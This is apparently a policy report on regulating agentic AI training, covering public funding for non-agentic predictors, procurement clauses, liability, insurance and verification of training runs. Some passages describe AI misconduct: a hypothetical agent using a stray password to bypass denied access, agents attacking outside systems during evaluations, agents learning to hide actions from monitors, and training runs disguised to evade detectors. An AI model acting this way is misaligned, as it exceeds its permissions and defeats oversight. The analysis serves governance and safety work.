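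**Public computing** becomes important if the small experiments work. TRT World quotes Bengio's hope that a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training at frontier scale. Chip time for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would cost roughly $12 million to $56 million on Epoch AI's assumptions about pretraining, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost ten times as much. These figures exclude the experiments that come before a final run. LawZero's initial funding might have covered the smaller run, but not the larger one. A government could afford either, but it would have to make the computing conditional on how the recipient trains its model, or it might subsidise another agent.

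**Lighter duties** would cost little but are harder to design than they seem. The working definition already excludes pure predictors, so their developers would have no agentic training to report. But a large predictor could still cross the EU's and California's thresholds for total compute, and its developer could then face the same duties as the developer of an agent. A government might relax the duties on loss of control, but it should keep those on security and misuse because someone could use Scientist AI to design a bioweapon or targeted propaganda, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

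Regulators could make consequence invariance the condition for lighter duties, but many companies would fail it. Bengio and colleagues rule out letting the results of deployment influence which predictor replaces the current one. A company would fail this condition if it tried two versions on its customers and kept the more popular one. Over many updates, the company might end up with a predictor that tells customers what they want to hear. An exemption would therefore have to cover how a company chooses between versions as well as how it trains each one.

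A charge on agentic training would probably raise money without changing many decisions. Northfield's agentic training, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost about $40 million to $340 million in chip time. A 10% charge would therefore raise $4 million to $34 million. The upper figure is about equal to LawZero's initial funding, and charges on a few such training runs could finance a serious research programme.

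An example shows why the charge would deter so little. Suppose a task takes an employee two hours with a non-agentic tool. At $60 an hour plus $1 for computing, it costs $121. If an agent does the same task for $20 and the employee spends 15 minutes checking the result, it costs $35. The charge would have to add $86 per task to make the tool competitive. If Northfield's agent did 100 million such tasks, even the highest estimate of its training cost would be $3.40 per task, so the charge would have to be about 25 times the cost of training.

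**Requiring non-agentic systems for named uses** would act on the market directly. United Nations University's *Beyond AGI* attributes to the Scientist AI paper a recommendation that governments require non-agentic designs in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and finance. The paper's policy discussion does not include this recommendation. It says that "we will need trustworthy AIs" as the stakes rise, for example in war or medical treatment, and expresses hope that policymakers will invest in safer approaches. It also accepts that narrow agents such as self-driving cars might be safe enough with limited actions and a guardrail. *Beyond AGI* also mentions treaties, which the paper does include among the necessary measures.

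The requirement may still be a good idea in some fields. It would be a small burden where a person already makes the decision, such as a doctor who receives a probability of cancer from a scan. Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person, but even these may not need an agent. A bank could use a predictor and one fixed rule to automatically block any payment with more than a 95% chance of being fraudulent. The requirement would be a much greater burden for work made up of many dependent actions, such as repairing a hospital's computer network during an attack. A law should therefore name particular tasks rather than whole fields, since healthcare includes both reading scans and repairing hospital networks.

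### Would non-agentic systems lose to agents?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete systems that only advise people. Part of his argument is economic. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a company that removes the person works faster and more cheaply. In the example of the $121 task, nearly all of the saving comes from the employee's time.

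Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which calculation to run next or which experiment to try should learn faster than one that passively receives data. If so, an agent could outperform a predictor even at prediction, and customers who wanted only advice would still get it from an agent.

In a partial reply, Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and a separate generator could propose the most informative ones for people to carry out. The system would then benefit from choosing its data without pursuing goals in the world. They also point to successful non-agentic systems in science, such as those that predict protein structures. This is a good answer for biology, where laboratory work is slow whoever chooses the experiment, but it is less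 convincing for AI research, where an agent can write and run an experiment in minutes and involving a person would slow every cycle.

The economic argument is therefore stronger than the argument about intelligence. Bengio seems to accept that the incentives are against him. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) summarises an interview in which he acknowledged that most leading laboratories still prefer autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. Supply-driven agency would make this worse, because a laboratory that wants to automate its own research will not switch to a predictor just because customers like one.

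### Could a predictor become an agent?

Anyone with access to a strong predictor can put it in a scaffold, a program that prompts it for what a skilled engineer would do next to reach a goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that a user could do this deliberately or by accident. How the law should classify the combined system depends on the definition of an agent, but the possibility of building one affects whether a subsidy would reduce risk at all.

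LawZero proposes keeping any agency in the scaffold, where people can read the code. Before the scaffold releases an answer or takes an action, the predictor estimates how much doing so would raise the risk of harm compared with doing nothing. Releasing an answer might raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, for instance, which roughly triples the odds. The scaffold withholds the answer if that increase exceeds its limit. This design has an advantage over an ordinary agent because an inspector can find the goal in the code.

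But the protection lasts only while the guardrail is in place. A thief who copied the predictor's weights could write a scaffold without the guardrail. Publishing the weights would let anyone do the same, so a government that paid for a very capable predictor should require strong security and let outsiders use it only through a controlled service. Even then, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent someone from using the predictor in an agentic system.

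### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor can influence the world without taking any action, because people respond to its answers. Suppose a widely trusted system estimates the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, customers leave their money in the bank, and the true chance is 5%. If it publishes 90%, customers withdraw their savings, and the true chance becomes 90%. Either prediction would be accurate, so a system optimised only for accuracy could give either one, and its answer could largely determine whether the bank survives.

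Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The system would then report 5%, and it would have no reason to choose a prediction for its effects. But such answers can be wrong once people see them. For example, a forecast that a road will be empty, made as though no driver would read it, fails if thousands of drivers read it and take that road. A second copy of the system could check whether publishing an answer would do harm, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as harm. The problem doesn't arise for most questions, such as whether a drug binds to a protein.

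### When a subsidy works without a restriction

A subsidy adds an option, while a restriction removes one. This difference is easy to miss with Scientist AI because LawZero's first product is meant to work alongside agents. Be Giant describes a guardrail that would watch systems such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that seem too risky. A completely new model that could replace those systems would come "maybe at the end", according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

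A good guardrail could increase the use of agents, since a bank that was afraid to deploy one might do so if a guardrail monitored it. That would be a success if the guardrail prevented more harm than the extra agents caused. But the guardrail would not displace agentic training, and a government that funded LawZero to have fewer agents might not get that result.

Subsidies can work on their own where buyers want a judgement that a person will act on and the main obstacle is the cost of developing a system to provide it. Examples include medical diagnosis, economic forecasting and drug discovery. If an honest predictor were as accurate as an agent and better at stating its uncertainty, many buyers would choose it without a law against using agents.

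Rules on buying and deploying AI can also work for guardrails without limits on training, but only if the guardrails are capable enough. Bengio told reporters that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If developers keep training more capable agents, the public cost of guardrails to match them will keep rising, and a limit on training agents would hold that cost down.

For work that is mainly taking actions, a subsidy would have to cover the whole value of the employee's time, so only a restriction is likely to change what companies buy. The same applies to a laboratory's own research. Market share is also the wrong measure of success if the danger is the one Cohen describes, because a single uncontrolled agent could cause a catastrophe even if predictors took 95% of the market.

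Funding alternatives to AI agents early could make it easier to restrict agents later. Bengio and colleagues argue that countries would agree on limits more easily if they could get many of AI's benefits safely. A government could begin with grants for a test in which a predictor and an ordinary language model both review the same 1,000 recorded agent actions, 50 of which led to harm. If the predictor caught more of the 50 with the same number of false alarms, and still did so on actions from more capable agents, the government would have a good case for funding a larger one.

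## Procurement rules and liability for deployed agents

Organisations that want work done will keep buying agents, however much governments spend on predictors. Procurement rules set the terms on which public bodies buy agents, and liability law determines who pays when an agent causes harm. Neither regulates how developers train models. They can change training only by making some kinds of agent less profitable to sell, and that takes several steps.

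| Step | Procurement | Liability | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applies | A public body buys an agent | An agent harms someone | The developer keeps the agent for itself, or nobody discovers the harm |
| It concerns autonomy | The contract limits what the agent may do alone | A court traces the harm to the agent's autonomy or to poor supervision | The contract deals with something else, or the cause is unclear |
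| The developer bears the cost | The buyer can detect a breach and stop paying | The developer pays the damages | The buyer tests too little, or a contract shifts the loss to the customer |
| Training is the cheapest response | Retraining costs less than changing the settings or losing the sale | Retraining costs less than the damages it avoids | A scaffold, a warning or a higher price is cheaper |

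A rule changes training only if all four steps hold. If each held 70% of the time, independently of the others, a rule would change training about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

### What public buyers require

American purchasing rules mostly fail to address unsupervised work by agents, because they are about bias and data. In memorandum M-26-04, the White House budget office told agencies to put "Unbiased AI Principles" into contracts for language models, to amend existing contracts before extending them, and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 (The Government Contractor, 2026). The principles require a model to be truthful and politically neutral, and an agent could meet both requirements while working unsupervised for a week.

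The Pentagon's version comes closer to covering training. Under guidance described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, officials may ask a supplier about model training, evaluations and safeguards, depending on the risk of the intended use. They could therefore ask what behavior the developer rewarded during training, although the guidance exists to check for bias. A supplier has 15 business days to answer a written notice about outputs that seem to break the principles.

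The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, has gone further. Its new AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and explicitly covers agentic systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Suppliers must report a material violation within 72 hours. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that they must make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately. The government can run its own tests, suspend use at any time, and expect notice within seven days of a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails. The clause gives the government real powers, but its mention of training concerns accuracy.

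An earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), circulated in March, would have required suppliers to give officials a way to oversee the system and intervene. Systems that used "agentic processes" would also have had to summarise their intermediate steps and decision points. A scaffold can do all of this by keeping a log and pausing the agent, so the developer would not have to retrain the model. The draft would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of their developers' discretionary policies, but it said suppliers would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply.

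Suppliers then got the buyer's terms changed. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft dropped a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and capped what a supplier would pay towards removing its system. The final clause sets that cap at 25% of the affected order, so a supplier that lost the contract for cause would owe at most $10 million on a $40 million order.

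The EU's rules for public bodies depend on what a system is for. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if, for example, it helps decide who receives benefits, asylum or a job. An organisation that deploys a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A public body must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and may not use a system that should be in the EU's database but isn't.

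The EU has postponed these duties, which were due in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duty most likely to influence training requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. It would not cover a coding agent that maintains a benefits office's website, however long the agent works alone.

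### A buyer with 5% of the revenue

Suppose a government buyer will renew its contract with Northfield, the invented developer, only if the agent asks a person for approval after every ten actions. Northfield has revenue of $20 billion a year. This buyer accounts for 5% of it, or $1 billion, and half of that $1 billion is profit.

Northfield has three options. It can retrain the model that all its customers use, at a cost of $40 million a year. It can keep that model and sell the buyer a restricted version, which costs $60 million a year to build, test and support. Or it can decline the sale. If it retrains the shared model, some other customers may dislike the interruptions and spend less. They pay $19 billion between them, so each 1% they cut costs Northfield $95 million in profit. If they cut x%, the yearly results in millions of dollars are:

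Retrain the shared model: 500 − 40 − 95x

Sell a restricted version: 500 − 60 = 440

Decline: 0

| Situation | Retrain the shared model | Sell a restricted version | Northfield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers hardly mind (x = 0.1) | +$450 million | +$440 million | Retrains |
| Other customers dislike interruptions (x = 2) | +$270 million | +$440 million | Restricted version |
| The buyer wants a model that never trained on long tasks. A second model costs $700 million a year, and other customers would cut 10% if they had to use it | −$490 million | −$200 million | Declines |

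Northfield retrains the shared model only if its other customers would cut their spending by less than about 0.2%. The buyer's $500 million is in both of the first two formulas, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A buyer's size determines whether Northfield makes the sale, but has almost no effect on whether it changes the training for everyone else's agent.

The restricted version would probably be the same model in a scaffold that stops it after ten actions. Training would still make the model just as persistent, and Northfield's own staff could keep using it without the scaffold. Internal use also makes retraining less profitable. If the agent's autonomy saves Northfield's researchers $100 million a year, retraining yields at most $360 million, and the restricted version is more profitable even if no other customer objects to the retrained model. Supply-driven agency therefore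 makes procurement rules less likely to change how developers train agents.

Procurement works best when other customers want the change too. Sun and colleagues rewarded an agent for asking good questions and respecting users' preferences, and its task score fell by only half a point. A contract that required such an agent might not lose Northfield any sales, and it could well improve the product for everyone.

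Buyers can also act together. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists model AI clauses from the EU, the Australian government and the GovAI Coalition, among others. If ten buyers, each providing 5% of Northfield's revenue, adopted the same limit on autonomy, only half of its revenue would come from customers who might object to retraining. The break-even point would rise to 0.4%, which is still low. But the restricted version would bring in the other half of the revenue, so Northfield would have good reason to train a model that worked well within the limit.

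### When the buyer wants fewer limits

In the largest dispute so far over the terms of an AI contract, the buyer wanted fewer restrictions than the developer. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and did not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" without these restrictions, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 the Secretary of War declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its removal from defence systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

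The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* cites Anthropic's statement that it had agreed to drop every restriction except those two. The contract was worth about 0.02% of the company's valuation, which had reportedly passed $900 billion by the time a court ruled. Anthropic could therefore afford to lose the contract alone, but the ban on contractors makes the real cost higher and harder to estimate.

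The appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. It held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, within the meaning of a procurement statute, by training it not to perform certain tasks, even without any bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes. In August, a federal court in California had set aside a separate designation, made under a law that requires the involvement of an adversary. Anthropic asked the appeals court in October to reconsider its ruling. If the ruling stands, a developer that trains its agents to stop or refuse takes a legal risk when it sells to the American government.

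A second article, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), points out that the government could use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Procurement can evidently push agents towards more autonomy as well as less. If a benefits office wants an agent that asks permission and the army wants one that never refuses, a developer can sell each a different version of the same model.

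*Law-Following AI*, a law review article, proposes taking this choice away from the buyer. Anyone who wants to deploy an agent in a high-stakes role, such as government, would first have to show that it follows the law even when told not to. The requirement is meant to address agents that break the law whenever doing so serves whoever instructs them. This risk is most serious in government, because immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. Although the requirement applies to deployment, it could also affect training, since a developer would probably have to train an agent to refuse illegal instructions to meet it.

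### Evidence from other products

Public purchasing has changed private markets before. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel, 2014) examines Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard. Private builders in those cities then adopted the standard more often than builders in similar cities, and more local suppliers acquired the expertise to meet it.

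Airbags are a less clear case. In the mid-1980s the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag, when hardly any manufacturer offered one. The order gave Ford experience with the technology and a guaranteed buyer. But in 1984 the government had also adopted a rule that phased in automatic protection for people in the front seats, so nobody can tell how much the purchase contributed to the later spread of airbags.

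Both examples involve features that other customers might want, as with an agent that asks good questions. A car manufacturer also saves money by building one design for everybody, whereas a software company can give each customer different settings at little cost, which is why Northfield's restricted version is cheap. A public buyer therefore probably has less influence over how agents are trained than the evidence from cars and buildings suggests.

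### Who pays when an agent does harm

Suppose a bank uses Northfield's agent to move customer records. When the system denies the agent access to one database, the agent finds an old password in a file, uses it to continue, and corrupts the records. Several kinds of liability might apply.

| Rule | What the injured person must prove | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone took less than reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The bank, if it gave the agent wide access without supervision; Northfield, if it knew of the habit and released the agent anyway |
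| Vicarious liability | The agent committed a wrong while working for someone | The bank, as an employer pays for an employee |
| Strict liability | The activity caused the harm | Whoever the law names: the bank for running the agent, or Northfield for training it |
| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Northfield, and possibly the maker of a faulty component |

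A developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing in negligence, however many agents it trains. Under strict liability, it also pays for accidents that happen despite that care, so each additional agent adds to its expected costs. A government could therefore rely on negligence to make developers train agents more carefully, but it would need strict liability to reduce the number of agents.

Negligence liability also gives developers a reason not to keep records. If Northfield had noted during training that its agent used stray passwords, a claimant could use the note to help prove that Northfield knew about the problem. Strict liability removes much of this disincentive, because the developer is liable whether or not it knew.

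Making the bank pay damages can still affect Northfield, because a bank that expects to pay $3 million a year should offer $3 million less for the agent, or buy a safer one. This works only if the bank can tell which agents are safer. If all agents look alike to customers, a developer earns nothing extra by spending more on careful training.

Vicarious liability has a further weakness if the agent cares only about serving its employer. *Law-Following AI* observes that such an agent has reason to avoid wrongs that are easy to detect and trace, since its employer would pay damages for them, but no such reason to avoid wrongs nobody would discover.

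### The new EU directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, regardless of fault. Inside Privacy explains that it now covers AI and other software and lets people claim for psychological harm and for damage to property of any value. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December.

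Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of the member states had published draft laws to implement the directive. Until a country has such a law in effect, a person generally cannot rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, someone harmed by an agent would have to sue under the old law, which did not clearly cover software.

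The directive helps claimants with their hardest task, proving what was wrong inside a complicated product. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* highlights the directive's presumptions about the burden of proof. A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A claimant could therefore ask for Northfield's reward functions and its list of known cheating, and if Northfield withheld them, the court could presume that its product was defective.

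The directive also covers some developers that the AI Act leaves out. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its manufacturer. Cursor, which turned another company's model into a coding agent, could therefore be liable for a defect in that agent, even though the AI Act's one-third compute threshold would normally exempt Cursor from a model developer's duties.

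But the directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. A bank customer who lost personal files might have a claim, but the bank could not recover the cost of rebuilding its records under it. Companies use most coding and office agents, so most of the damage these agents cause is likely to fall outside the directive. In 2025 the European Commission also dropped a proposed companion directive on fault-based claims, which leaves claims against careless deployers to national law.

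### American bills and cases

The United States has no comparable federal law, so claims over agents depend mainly on state law. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defects. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. CNA describes a later Senate proposal that would impose a "duty of care" on AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence of their precautions. An official could enforce such a duty before anyone was hurt, whereas private lawsuits usually come after an injury.

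Prosecutors could also use existing law. CNA notes that if an agent committed fraud or broke into a computer, the Justice Department could argue that the company behind it had recklessly or knowingly allowed this. Recklessness would be hard to prove if the company had tested its agent, and easier to prove if the company had ignored its own warnings.

So far, courts have dealt with systems simpler than agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada, as the deployer, compensate a passenger after its chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app, over the death of a teenager. In California, job applicants may sue Workday, which supplies screening software, as a legal agent of the employers that use it. These cases suggest that courts will not excuse a company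 because software made the mistake. They do not settle how a court would divide liability when an AI agent chooses many steps on its own in a customer's systems.

### What a developer expects to pay

Even a clear rule deters a developer only in proportion to what it expects to pay. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and the developer would have to pay for all of it:

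0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

A change in training that halved the risk would save the developer $5 million a year, so it would be worth making if it cost less than that. If claimants could prove their case only 30% of the time, the saving would fall to $1.5 million. An expected bill of $10 million could easily justify paying for better graders, but it is small compared with what Northfield already spends on agentic training, so the company would not stop training agents to avoid it.

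Liability weakens further when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose the same 0.1% chance applies to a loss of $1 trillion, and the developer is worth $100 billion:

Expected harm: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

Most the developer expects to pay: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

A precaution that costs $200 million and halves the risk would spare other people $500 million a year in expected harm. It would save the developer only $50 million in expected liability, so a developer guided by liability would not take it. Strict liability would not change this, because the developer still could not pay more than its assets are worth. Some developers are worth far more than $100 billion, but this does not help much, because shares in a company that had just caused a trillion-dollar disaster would be worth very little by the time anyone tried to collect.

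The developer also uses its own estimate of the risk. If its managers put the annual chance of the $10 billion accident at one in 100,000, their expected liability is only $100,000 a year. A regulator reviewing a safety case can dispute that estimate before the accident, while a court normally considers it only afterwards.

### Insurance priced by agency

An insurer has to estimate the risk in advance, since it will pay the claims. Boddy and Joseph propose that insurers base premiums on an agent's measured agency and where it works, and that the state require a minimum level of cover. Agents with high agency in sensitive fields would cost more to insure unless they had safety mechanisms. They cite car insurers, which pushed for airbags to become standard.

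Suppose the bank's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000, and with 30% added for the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $650,000. An agent that worked in short, supervised stretches might have a 0.2% chance of the same loss, and a premium of $130,000. If autonomy saves the bank $2 million a year, the bank will pay the higher premium and keep the autonomous agent. But suppose requiring a person's approval for payments costs $200,000 a year and cuts the autonomous agent's risk to 0.3%. The premium falls to $195,000, and the bank saves $255,000 overall. Insurance would probably lead to many such precautions and only a modest reduction in autonomy.

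Insurance could influence training more than a single buyer can. If insurers charged each customer $650,000 a year to cover Northfield's agent and $300,000 to cover a rival's because of how Northfield trained its model, 1,000 Northfield customers would pay an extra $350 million a year in premiums. Northfield could not solve that by making a restricted version for one buyer, so it would have a much stronger reason to retrain the shared model.

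Insurers would first have to tell the two agents apart. Boddy and Joseph's measures are not ready for this, and insurers don't have the decades of accident records for agents that they had for cars. Records of incidents and training would help, so the disclosure form would be useful here too.

Losses from agents may also come all at once. If 1,000 banks each have an independent 1% chance per year of a $50 million loss, an insurer can expect and plan for about ten claims a year, or $500 million. If all the banks use the same model and one faulty update causes the losses, the insurer owes nothing in most years, then $50 billion in the year of the faulty update. It would have to hold large reserves, cap its payments or refuse to cover the banks.

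### Harm too large to insure

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate, and the same conduct also risked a catastrophe that nobody could pay for, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose a way of training agents has a 1% chance each year of a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion one. The expected cost of the larger accident is $100 million a year. To make the developer pay that amount through the small accidents, which happen once a century, a court would have to award:

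$100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion

The developer would then owe $10 billion in punitive damages for an accident that did $10 million of harm. The logic is sound, but the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so Congress or the states would probably have to change the law. A judge would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which experts cannot agree on. The remedy works only if small accidents happen before the large one and have the same causes.

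Pooling liability is a more familiar solution. Operators of American nuclear power stations must buy private insurance and then share the cost of any accident that exceeds it, up to a limit. Large AI developers could do the same. Each would then have a reason to watch the others' training, because it would share the cost of their mistakes. A pool of five companies worth $100 billion each would still cover at most half of a $1 trillion loss, and no pool could compensate for human extinction.

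### What these levers do well

Purchasing rules and liability make use of what buyers know about how they use an agent, which neither regulators nor developers know. Northfield cannot know whether a bank has connected its agent to a test database or to live payments, but the bank knows and can set limits accordingly. A rule on training has to impose the same duties in both cases.

Rules on deployed agents also place little burden on developers when nothing is wrong. Under rules on training, an agent that designs video game levels might meet every condition in the working definition of agentic training, and its developer would have to file the same form as Northfield. Under liability law, that developer would pay damages only if somebody got hurt.

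A customer who builds an agent by putting a predictor in a scaffold escapes a rule on training but is as liable for carelessness as anyone else. The GSA clause likewise applies to what the government buys, however the supplier made it. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued for this approach when he wrote that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia has an interest in keeping rules away from training, but his approach is probably right for protecting government data.

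Regulating through procurement is also quick. GSA went from first draft to working policy in about seven months without new legislation, and officials can suspend a product on the day they find a problem.

### Training and use without a sale

The GSA clause does not apply when a contractor uses a model only in its own internal systems. Product liability applies only once a manufacturer puts a product on the market or into service. Neither would normally cover a developer that trains an agent for its own research and never sells it. Much of the evidence for supply-driven agency concerns such agents.

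Negligence law covers some of these cases, because a claimant doesn't have to be a customer. Hugging Face could in principle have sued when OpenAI's agents attacked it during an evaluation, and so could the three companies whose systems Claude models entered during cybersecurity tests. But the damages might be small. If each of the three companies had spent $2 million on repairs, the total would be $6 million, or 0.03% of revenue for a developer the size of Northfield. A victim also has to find out who was responsible.

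Some of the most important events in training harm nobody at the time, so no one can sue over them, and no contract covers them. For example, an agent may learn to hide its actions from the staff who monitor it, and the developer may then use that agent to build the next model.

A public buyer could try to extend its terms to the developer's own conduct, for example by buying agents only from companies that monitor their internal agents and report incidents in training. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, which could serve this purpose if it covered incidents in a supplier's own laboratory. The developer could not comply with such terms by selling a restricted version, so the size of the purchase would matter. But a developer that valued the contract less than its freedom to train could decline the sale and continue training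 as before.

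## Checking what developers train

A law on training would bind even a developer that gave up a public contract, but only if somebody could check what the developer trains. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared training runs happened as described and find any undeclared ones. Evidence that helps with one of these tasks can be useless for the other. For example, a complete log of one run doesn't show whether another run exists.

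| Evidence | What an inspector can observe | Can it confirm a declared run? | Can it reveal an undeclared run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and rentals | How much computing a company could use | Only an upper limit on its size | It can give a reason to ask |
| Data-centre power | When the chips run, and how hard | Roughly | Yes, at a site the inspector knows about |
| Type of workload | Whether chips are training a model or running a finished one | Partly | Yes, but less reliably for reinforcement learning |
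| Contracts with environment suppliers | Which tasks the developer bought, and when | Yes, for bought tasks | It can suggest that one is coming |
| Training logs and saved models | What happened at each stage | Yes, in the most detail | Only through gaps in the records |
| Graders | What the developer rewarded | Yes | No |
| Staff testimony | What people did, and why | Yes | Yes, if somebody comes forward |

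The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Many properties of a model are hard to verify even for the company that made it.

### Confirming a declared run

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that regulators do this by comparing estimates of a run's compute from different records. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published this outside study, which does not represent the Commission's position. In the earlier worked example, the token count and the record of a thousand chips running for 47 days both gave 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the electricity records covered 150 days, the developer would have to explain the other 103 days.

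Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates of training compute as evidence of a violation, which is too loose for enforcing a threshold. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU's threshold, and the gap would be only about threefold. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a regulator should ask for an explanation whenever the gap is larger than that.

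All these figures may come from the developer, so a consistent set of false ones would pass the check. Cloud companies' billing records are a useful outside check because they include how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. They are less useful if the developer owns the cloud company. Erben and colleagues also point out that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign governments' help to demand the records. They suggest encouraging developers to provide the records voluntarily.

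Inspectors need the logs, the graders and saved versions of the model to check what the developer trained the agent to do, because matching totals do not show this. They could pick recorded rollouts at random, feed them to the version of the model that supposedly produced them, and check that it would plausibly have generated them. Processing text with a model takes much less compute than training on it. Checking 1% of the rollouts in the worked example would take about 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.25% of the compute for the whole run. If the developer had falsified 3% of its records, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

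Inspectors could test a grader by giving it work produced by cheating. Northfield, for example, reported moving the test questions out of its agent's reach. An inspector could submit a small model trained on those questions and see whether the grader still gives it the full reward.

Checking what developers train takes people who can read training code. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI have the right skills, but a regulator could rely on them only if their contracts let them report directly to the regulator.

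### Finding a run that nobody declared

To find undeclared training runs, regulators first need to know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Governments could also map large clusters using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy data. A US executive order, in force until January 2025, required companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips. The worked example needs only 1,000 chips, so a map limited to clusters above that threshold would not include its cluster.

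A regulator might also detect an undeclared training run from a model's test scores. Erben and colleagues propose using scaling laws in reverse to estimate a model's training compute from its performance. The method works poorly for agentic training, because a developer can greatly improve a model without repeating the original pretraining, as Cursor did. Still, if a model suddenly got much better at long tasks and its developer had declared no new training, a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

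Contracts with environment suppliers can give earlier warning. At the prices Barber and Denain found, an order for 50,000 tasks would cost $10 million to $100 million, and the supplier would have invoices for it. But contracts don't cover environments that developers build in-house, so they provide the weakest evidence about the agents that developers most plausibly train for their own use.

Employees can reveal things that invoices and sensors would not, such as that a training run described as being for office work mostly trained an agent for AI research. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. MIRI's treaty would add interviews with researchers and incentives for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so interviewing many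 of them is feasible. Employees will be able to reveal less if agents take over more of the work and fewer people see each run.

### What sensors can recognise

An inspector at a known data centre wants to distinguish training from inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists possible signs of frontier training, including the number of chips, their steady use near peak speed and the patterns of communication between them.

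Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to detect training runs from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. They then repeatedly disguised training runs to try to evade it. The results assume that the developer cannot tamper with the readings, and preventing tampering would require secure hardware. Rahman works at MIRI, whose proposed treaty depends on this kind of monitoring.

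Inspectors who use their own sensors don't have to trust the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) instead modelled a single meter for a whole site. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm.

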